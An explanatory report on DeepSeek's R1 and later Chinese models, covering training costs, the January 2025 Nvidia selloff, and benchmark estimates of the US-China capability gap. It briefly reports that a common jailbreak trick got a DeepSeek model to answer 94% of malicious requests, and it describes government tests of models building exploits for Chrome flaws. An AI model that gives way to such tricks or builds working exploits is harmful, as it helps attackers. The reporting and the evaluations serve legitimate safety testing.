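# How views of DeepSeek and China's AI capacity changed after January 2025

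## January 2025: DeepSeek R1, Nvidia's fall and the "Sputnik moment"

The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, in Hangzhou in 2023. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a model that scored about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning system on mathematics and programming tests, at a small fraction of the price. One week later, shares of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, fell 17% in a day. The two events started an argument about China's AI capacity that was still going on at the end of 2026.

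Within weeks, people had settled on two competing explanations for DeepSeek's success. The outlier explanation is that DeepSeek succeeded because it was an unusual firm, so its success doesn't tell us much about Chinese AI in general. The systemic explanation is that China's wider AI industry, talent and policy produced DeepSeek, so more such firms should follow. The difference matters to investors, who price American AI companies partly on how many rivals they expect, and to US officials, who base trade restrictions on guesses about what Chinese firms can do without American hardware.

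### The company and the model

High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund that Liang co-founded in 2015, funded DeepSeek. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traced the link in its early 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-speed trading funds can profit from computing even billionths of a second faster, so they often run their own data centres and pay engineers to get more out of the hardware. Training a large AI model requires much the same skill. American AI laboratories told CSIS that they also recruit from trading firms.

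R1 is a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such a model needs computing power for training, which sets its parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned), and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. The computing power needed for inference grows with use. R1 is also a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps on hard problems but takes more computing power per answer. R1 is open-weight, so anyone may download its parameters and run the model, though DeepSeek kept the training data private.

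DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024, and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version called R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error alone, a technique known as reinforcement learning. For each question the model generated 16 answers, and a simple program checked whether the final number was right or whether the code passed its tests. Each answer then received a score relative to its own group:

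A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the positively scored answers more likely. Because each answer is scored against the others, DeepSeek did not need a separate model to estimate how good each one was, which saved computing power. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added about 800,000 training examples and further reinforcement learning.

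The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. o1 led modestly on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and by a wide margin on short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. It also acknowledged that its filter for keeping test questions out of the training data could not catch paraphrases. Even with these caveats, R1 was close to the most capable publicly released models at the time.

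R1 differed from its competitors more in price than in scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study from Italy's central bank, puts OpenAI's price at about 27 times DeepSeek's. The low price was also hard to dismiss as a promotional offer because R1's weights were open. Any company with suitable chips could host R1 and sell access to it, so the cost of renting chips would limit what anyone could charge.

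### What the cost figures cover

Markets reacted most to a different figure, the cost of training. That cost depends on which chips DeepSeek used, and US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, had limited its choice. The October 2022 controls limited a chip's processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip that complied with the limits, and sold it legally in China until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. CSIS found that until then, Chinese customers were getting chips so close to the originals that there was almost no market for large-scale smuggling.

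In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying the H800 GPU hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used the same method for R1, in figures it published only in September 2025.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, official training run | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
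| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to the $294,000 that many reports gave as the cost of R1. That figure covers turning V3 into R1, by way of R1-Zero, but not the cost of V3 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains this, although its subheading gives $300,000 as the cost of the whole model.

Some people thought the figures were false. Three days before the market fell, the entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a "ccp state psyop" and accused it of faking its low costs. The arithmetic does not support this accusation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model with these specifications and estimates about 2.5 million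 GPU-hours, within about 10% of the figure DeepSeek reported. University researchers in the United States also reproduced some of the V3 and R1 results within weeks.

The V3 figure is sound as the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek wrote that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", the many trial runs that show which design choices work. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, objected in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that "the cited numbers are not yet true". He then added a note clarifying that he was criticizing the public's reading of the numbers, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusion openly. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly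 300 times the V3 figure. That estimate is closer to the cost of building a company that can work out how to train such a model, whereas the V3 figure is roughly the cost of repeating the run once the method is known.

Comparisons with American models need the same care. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's chip time with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a model that performed no better. Llama took about eleven times as much chip time. In dollars the gap looks like thirty to one, because the Stanford AI Index, which Taboga cites, puts Llama's training at $170 million. But at DeepSeek's own rate of $2 an hour, Llama's chip time comes to about $62 million, so much of the apparent gap comes from different accounting. The remaining gap is real and fairly easy to explain, since Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, eleven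 times as many as V3. CSIS judged DeepSeek's savings to be in line with the existing trend, in which better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, but was surprised that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them.

OpenAI raised another doubt on 29 January, when it said that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models by training on their outputs. If so, OpenAI had paid part of R1's true cost. CSIS considered the evidence quite strong, since early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3 had trained on web pages and would have absorbed any AI-written text they contained. That could also explain the ChatGPT answers. The charge remains unproven. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, could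 not rule out copying but noted that other laboratories had since achieved high performance through reinforcement learning without copying.

### From cheap training to Nvidia's fall

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares closed just under 17% lower. The company lost $593 billion in market value, more than double the previous one-day record on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, Reuters). The V3 report, with its cost figure, had been public for a month and R1 for a week, but DeepSeek was now getting more attention. Over the weekend its free app had been climbing Apple's US download chart, on its way to overtaking ChatGPT at the top.

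Investors reasoned roughly that, since a small company had trained a near-frontier model for under $6 million, other developers would learn to do the same and would need far fewer chips than analysts had forecast. Nvidia's share price rested on those forecasts. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at a wealth-management firm, described the consequences to Reuters as "less demand for chips" and less need for new power plants and large data centres. Share price movements fitted this reasoning. Vertiv, which builds data-centre infrastructure, dropped 29.9% and the power company Vistra 28.3%. Meta, a large buyer of chips that would gain if AI became cheaper, rose 1.9% between 24 and 27 January. Taboga cautions that companies also reported earnings in those days, and that the figures show a pattern but do not prove its cause. The contrast with July 2026 is still suggestive, because when another Chinese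 model, Kimi K3, launched at near-frontier prices, rival Chinese developers suffered the steepest losses.

Investors' reasoning started from a weak comparison. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, repeated the claim as many investors heard it, that DeepSeek had developed its model for 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost OpenAI. That compares the cost of a single training run with a whole development budget. The worse mistake was to assume that developers want a fixed amount of AI and will buy fewer chips once each chip does more. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued at the time that laboratories spend any saving on training a smarter model. Users also find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Reasoning models also increase demand for chips because they generate many more tokens per answer.

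Some professionals said that day that the market had overreacted, though not always for good reasons. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager whose firm held almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was meant for phones and personal computers and so would not affect the data-centre business. The model has 671 billion parameters, which is far too many for a phone, but Morgan was right that the shares had fallen too far.

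Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and rose 85% to $81.6 billion in the same quarter a year later. In the quarter to July 2026 it reached $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2026). The growth did not depend on China, and the company's forecasts no longer assumed any data-centre chip revenue from there. These results refute the prediction that cheap training would shrink the market, but they do not show that DeepSeek enlarged it, since spending on AI was climbing for other reasons and nobody can observe what would have happened without R1. According to Siegler (2026) in *DeepSought*, a retrospective written a year after the crash, Nvidia's share price had largely recovered within a couple of weeks but stayed depressed until the summer. By the time of that retrospective, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was calling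 the episode "a massive overreaction in the West".

Investors had conflated the claim that AI would need fewer chips with the claim that a Chinese company could build a model close to the best American ones. The first claim was wrong, but the recovery in Nvidia's shares has no bearing on the second.

### The comparison with Sputnik

On Sunday 26 January, the day before Nvidia's shares fell, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet Union's launch of the first artificial satellite in October 1957. In *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, written before US markets opened, Hetzner (2025) took the post as a sign that China had caught up and might be about to pull ahead.

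The Sputnik comparison describes the shock well. In both cases, a rival that many Americans had thought of as a follower demonstrated an ability that anyone could check, with a radio receiver in 1957 and a free download in 2025. Siegler adds that the United States was close to reaching space when Sputnik went up, so the launch changed the American mood more than the state of rocketry. If CSIS is right that R1's efficiency was on trend, R1 also changed the mood more than the state of the technology. President Trump called R1 a "wakeup call".

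The Sputnik comparison describes the achievement less well. The Soviet Union did something no country had done before, whereas R1 roughly equalled a model that OpenAI was already selling. Soviet engineers kept their rocket designs secret, but DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained its methods, which Andreessen, in another post, called "a profound gift to the world". American laboratories with far more chips could adopt those methods at once. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik on its own rocket, while DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia hardware. Sputnik was a government project, and the first serious commentators disagreed about whether R1 was in any useful sense the work of the Chinese state.

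### Two early readings

On 4 February 2025, in *China's innovation paradox*, the economist George Magnus (2025) described DeepSeek as a prime example of a technological island of excellence in a largely weak economy. The advanced industries that Beijing favours made up about 13% of China's output in 2022, while over 80% of the economy was, in Magnus's account, sluggish, held back by property, local-government debt and weak consumer demand. Innovation raises a country's productivity only when it spreads, and Magnus doubts that it can spread well under institutions that put the party's control first. He offers Japan as a warning: in 1987 an American academic predicted its growing supremacy in semiconductors, robotics and much else, but its share of the world economy has since fallen a long way despite its excellent firms.

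People who call DeepSeek an exception often have this kind of argument in mind, but it supports their view less than it seems to. The weaknesses Magnus describes are in China's property sector and local government. Magnus lists artificial intelligence as a whole among the dynamic sectors, alongside batteries and electric vehicles, where China has many strong companies. One could therefore agree with the whole essay and still expect China to produce several more companies like DeepSeek.

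Ten days later, Ruby Scanlon of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argued in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that the company's success "is not an isolated event" and comes from a state-backed strategy. China's government made AI a national priority in 2017. By 2022 the country had more than 2,100 public-private investment funds for strategic industries, with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, and at least 17 provinces have promised AI companies vouchers for computing time. DeepSeek obtained an official high-tech status that brings tax relief and access to subsidies.

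Much of this support has no visible connection to R1. The vouchers are worth up to about $300,000 per company, while High-Flyer had spent around $180 million of its own money on two data centres by mid-2022. Scanlon also cites a 1-trillion-yuan programme from the Bank of China, but it came three days after R1's release and cannot have helped to produce it. Scanlon's case is stronger on education. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's technical staff trained almost entirely in China, and any Chinese company can hire from the same pool. Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, has been the second-largest recipient of a national research programme that has paid out $3 billion.

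DeepSeek's funding suggests the opposite. Liang paid for the company out of the resources of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had no plans to raise outside money in 2024, so he could let researchers pursue general AI with no product in sight. Few founders anywhere are in that position. Scanlon does see a role for the state, arguing that a 2021 crackdown on speculative investment pushed High-Flyer towards AI research. But High-Flyer owned 1,000 graphics chips in 2019, so the crackdown can at most have sped up a shift that had already begun.

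High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the most advanced AI chips of the time, before the October 2022 controls stopped their sale to China. Scanlon dates the purchase to 2021, and CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report that the fund had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned that many. The stockpile gave DeepSeek's engineers an early start and plenty of practice, and it is probably the best single piece of evidence that DeepSeek was an outlier. But DeepSeek used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model and trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which any Chinese company with the money could buy legally for a year.

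By mid-February 2025, the evidence suggested that DeepSeek was an unusual company drawing on a shared supply of engineers. It could not show how much each had contributed, because both explanations predict a single success. Resolving the dispute further requires splitting it into three questions, whose answers may not all support the same explanation.

DeepSeek's own scores put R1 about level with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming and behind it on science and factual questions, but these were public tests that a developer can prepare for. Other Chinese firms should struggle to match DeepSeek if it is an outlier, because they lack Liang's money and early chips, but several should manage it within a year or two if its success is systemic. R1 provides no evidence on whether China can build such models without American chips, because all its recorded training ran on Nvidia hardware.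 Liang had told an interviewer in 2024 that money was never DeepSeek's difficulty: "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

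## How far behind the United States? The tests of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2026, Stanford's AI Index described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". DeepSeek's own test results put its new model, V4 Pro, about two months behind the most capable publicly released models, while a US government laboratory put it eight months behind. The lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier date when the best American models reached the same level. Estimates of it depend on which tasks the testers choose, how they weight them and how they convert scores into time. For long or unfamiliar tasks, the evidence supports a lag of roughly eight months. The gap was much smaller on competition mathematics and everyday questions.

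### CAISI's two evaluations of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. CAISI did not estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was. It also found a serious weakness in safety, as distinct from capability. When testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

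DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A week later CAISI (2026) called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and rated it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In its own report, DeepSeek rated V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

CAISI combined its results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model i has a capability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

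p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best matched which models solved which tasks. It then put the capabilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 58% of the time. But on an easy task that V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.6% of the time, so the same difference in capability would separate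 their scores by less than 5 percentage points.

To estimate the gap in months, CAISI plotted each country's strongest models by release date and fitted a trend line to each group. The American line was about eight months ahead.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
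| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
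| Overall capability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI's own results lend some support to DeepSeek's two-month figure. On the five mathematics and science tests, V4 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 and beat Opus 4.6 on four. It fell far behind on the cybersecurity test and on the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot train for them. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a set of its questions that only a few outside parties may have seen.

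V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on the held-out one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, showed nearly the same pattern, trailing by 8 and 37. The simpler explanation is that the public tests had become too easy to separate good models from the best. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models of all periods by one set of benchmarks, since every benchmark is "a product of a particular era". DeepSeek may also have trained V4 for the public tests, but these scores don't establish it.

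### How far to trust the eight months

An American agency testing a Chinese rival invites suspicion, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, added to it by using the first evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. That is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly, but it does not show that the set was fair to begin with.

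The size of the gap depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, then weighted the benchmarks within each area equally. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counted for a fifth of the total, while three mathematics benchmarks shared another fifth. As a result, the three benchmarks on which V4 trailed most, out of the nine it took, carried half the weight. V4's cybersecurity score was also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model for the rest. Someone choosing a model to tutor students in mathematics could reasonably use other weights and find a much smaller gap. CAISI's weights seem defensible for judging whether Chinese models can do long, unfamiliar technical work.

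A poor test setup could also have held V4 back. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. This rules out a badly broken installation, but GPQA-Diamond is a set of science questions, while the software and cybersecurity tests require a model to work as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On those tests, CAISI ran all models through the same agent software with the same token limits, and V4 might have done better with software designed for it. Keeping PortBench private prevents models from being trained on it, but it also means outsiders cannot check the test.

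CAISI's findings on cost moved in DeepSeek's favour, which makes simple bias less likely. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

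### Why Stanford's gap was only 2.7%

The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 there and the best Chinese model 1,464. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, repeated the resulting 2.7% gap and Stanford's observation that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

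Arena's points work much like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so for a lead of 39 points the expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside, which is a small but real lead.

The 2.7%, by contrast, has no clear meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%. Either way, voters would still choose the American model 56% of the time.

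Stanford's comparison also measures a different kind of performance, so a near-tie on Arena is compatible with a wide gap on PortBench. Most visitors to a chatbot site ask things that both models can handle, and they vote partly on tone and presentation. They rarely ask a model to rewrite a program in another language and then check that it works. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, made a similar distinction in the China Daily article, calling Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

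Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also reports the gap as a percentage. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, its figure was about 3%. The steady fall is evidence that Chinese models were gaining on whichever tests Bloomberg used. The percentage cannot be converted into months, and it may be shrinking partly because every good model is nearing full marks on some tests.

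### Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek's place in it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an analysis covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. American companies built every model that set a new high on the index during that time.

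Using later data, Epoch AI calculated that the index's leading score had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, with American models setting every new high. The table compares each DeepSeek model's release date with the date when that line passed the model's score, based on scores as of 1 September 2026.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Index score | American trend reached that score | Lag |
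|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2 months |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | January 2025 | 5 months |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | May 2025 | 7 months |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | July 2025 | 9 months |
| V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | December 2025 | 8 months |

These lags are approximate. R1's is two months, but Epoch, using earlier scores and its own way of matching models, found a lag of at least four months for every Chinese model. Measured this way, DeepSeek came closest to the frontier with R1, the model that made it famous, and then lost ground for more than a year because American companies improved faster than it did. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher on the index than V4 when it came out, so DeepSeek's slide does not show how Chinese AI in general progressed.

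Epoch's index also supports CAISI's result. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first American model to score at least as high as V4, which again gives a lag of just over eight months. The two measures are not fully independent, because both use public benchmarks.

A small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points above V4, well within the margin of error. But the first American model to reach that higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so the same method gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of only five months. American companies release new leading models every few months, so a Chinese model that scores just below one of them appears much further behind. Comparing both models with the trend line smooths out these jumps and is probably fairer. It gives a lag of about eight months for Kimi K2.6 and nine for V4.

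Another Epoch figure, four months, is often confused with these. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It did not compare countries. The gap had widened slightly from Epoch's previous estimate of three months, in October 2025. Because many leading open-weight models are Chinese, the four months can be mistaken for China's lag, which would wrongly suggest that the average of seven had nearly halved. But Epoch also put the open-closed gap at eight index points, which take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year. Eight points is also about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

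### Estimates by named people and the newest results

Public statements about the gap were mostly vaguer than the tests. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". He attributed the gap partly to export controls and partly to Chinese start-ups' limited capital. His description covers almost any figure above three months, including CAISI's estimate two weeks later.

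A more testable exchange followed in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, predicted that a Chinese equivalent would probably come in the first quarter of 2027. Shen (2026) reported in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, replied that it would come within 2026. Musk's date implies a lag of seven to ten months, and Tang's implies less than seven. By 1 September, no Chinese model had matched Fable 5's score of 162.5 on Epoch's index. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3.

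In October Tang told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture. This is consistent with the June forecast, since a company can match a particular model while its country remains weaker in the underlying technology. In the same article Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and only two to three months behind since. Epoch's figures contradict both estimates. The longest lag it found since 2023 was 14 months, and no lag was as short as three months. Zhang was describing a change in the gap, and the remark does not show what Zhang believed before 2025.

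Two new American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and took the top two places on Epoch's index, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% predates both. On 26 November SemiAnalysis published *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which compares them with other models, including new ones from Alibaba and Moonshot, on 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top four places, and Google's two best models came fifth and sixth, with 10.9% and 10.1%. No Chinese model, therefore, scored more than about half as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. The true difference in ability may be larger, because safety filters stopped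 the two leading models from answering some questions. SemiAnalysis had launched the benchmark only that month, so there is no long record of American scores to show how many months behind the Chinese models are.

The most recent estimate of the gap in months is from 27 November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months. Ahmed cited export controls, China's still-maturing chips and an American crackdown on distillation. The estimate is weaker evidence than CAISI's measurement because nine months is the top of a range and the wording is cautious, but it is much more consistent with the SemiAnalysis results than a gap of 3% would be.

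Even an exact lag would be of limited use for predicting what would happen if American laboratories deliberately slowed down to work on safety. On 1 December tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) considered this case in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. In their view, the outcome depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown, built with domestic chips, talent and data, and how much derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation. A Chinese laboratory that relied mainly on its own research would keep advancing during an American pause and could close an eight-month gap in about eight months, whereas one that relied mainly on copying American models would slow down soon after the American laboratories did. Before the pause, both could show the same steady lag on every benchmark.

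## Kimi K3 and the other Chinese developers

By November 2025 at least one other Chinese company had matched DeepSeek, which suggests that DeepSeek was not an exception. That month CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and found it at least as capable as any Chinese model available when it was released. CAISI saw this as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies building models as good as the country's best.

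K2 Thinking narrowly beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, solving 56.2% of the tasks against 54.8%. GPT-5 solved 63.0%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the two Chinese models tied at 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. These results show that another Chinese developer had matched DeepSeek on these tests, but few people noticed. In its first month, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

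The lead among Chinese developers then kept changing. CAISI ranked DeepSeek's V4 first among Chinese models in May 2026. By late June, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests. Moonshot retook the lead in July.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet and nearly twice the size of V4. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

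R1 had sold for about a twenty-seventh of its American rival's price. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the actual saving was smaller because K3 writes at length. Taboga notes that it produced about 130 million tokens in the Artificial Analysis tests, twice the median for other models. Running the whole set cost $2,437 with K3, which is 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared. A China specialist quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) called it an "ambitious, even risky" attempt to shed the image of Chinese models as the cheap option. Demand was still so high that within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

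### Had China caught up?

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* stated that the American lead "is gone". The article relied mainly on votes from Arena, where K3 ranked first for front-end code, the part of a website that visitors see, and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for text in general. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion two days after K3's release in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports his argument that K3 had cut the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

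Scores on the Artificial Analysis index support Fedasiuk's arithmetic. Only two models scored higher than K3, and one of them, Fable 5, was released five weeks before it. But the gap is unusually short because K3 scored just above Opus 4.8, so the gap is measured from Fable 5.

Epoch AI's trend line gives a longer lag. K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, about two points above the August version of V4 Pro, whose score the American trend had reached in December 2025. That trend rises 14 points a year, so it reached K3's score just under two months later, around early February 2026, some five months before K3's release. By the same method, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, lagged by eight months and V4 by nine, so K3 narrowed the gap.

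Most of the specialists who responded to the claim gave similar estimates. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the lag at six months, and at least four. He noted that Moonshot had run all its tests at maximum effort, and he expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practical use than on benchmarks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, found K3 about equal in coding sessions to the best public models of early 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire kept to the estimate of six to eight months, which Fedasiuk had said no longer held. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, and Fable 5 on 12.

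The most careful outside assessment of K3 covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government testing bodies, published it jointly a week after the release. In ExploitBench, the first of its two tests, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and must build a working attack from it. The test includes 41 flaws, and a model earns credit for each stage it completes. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most severe result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

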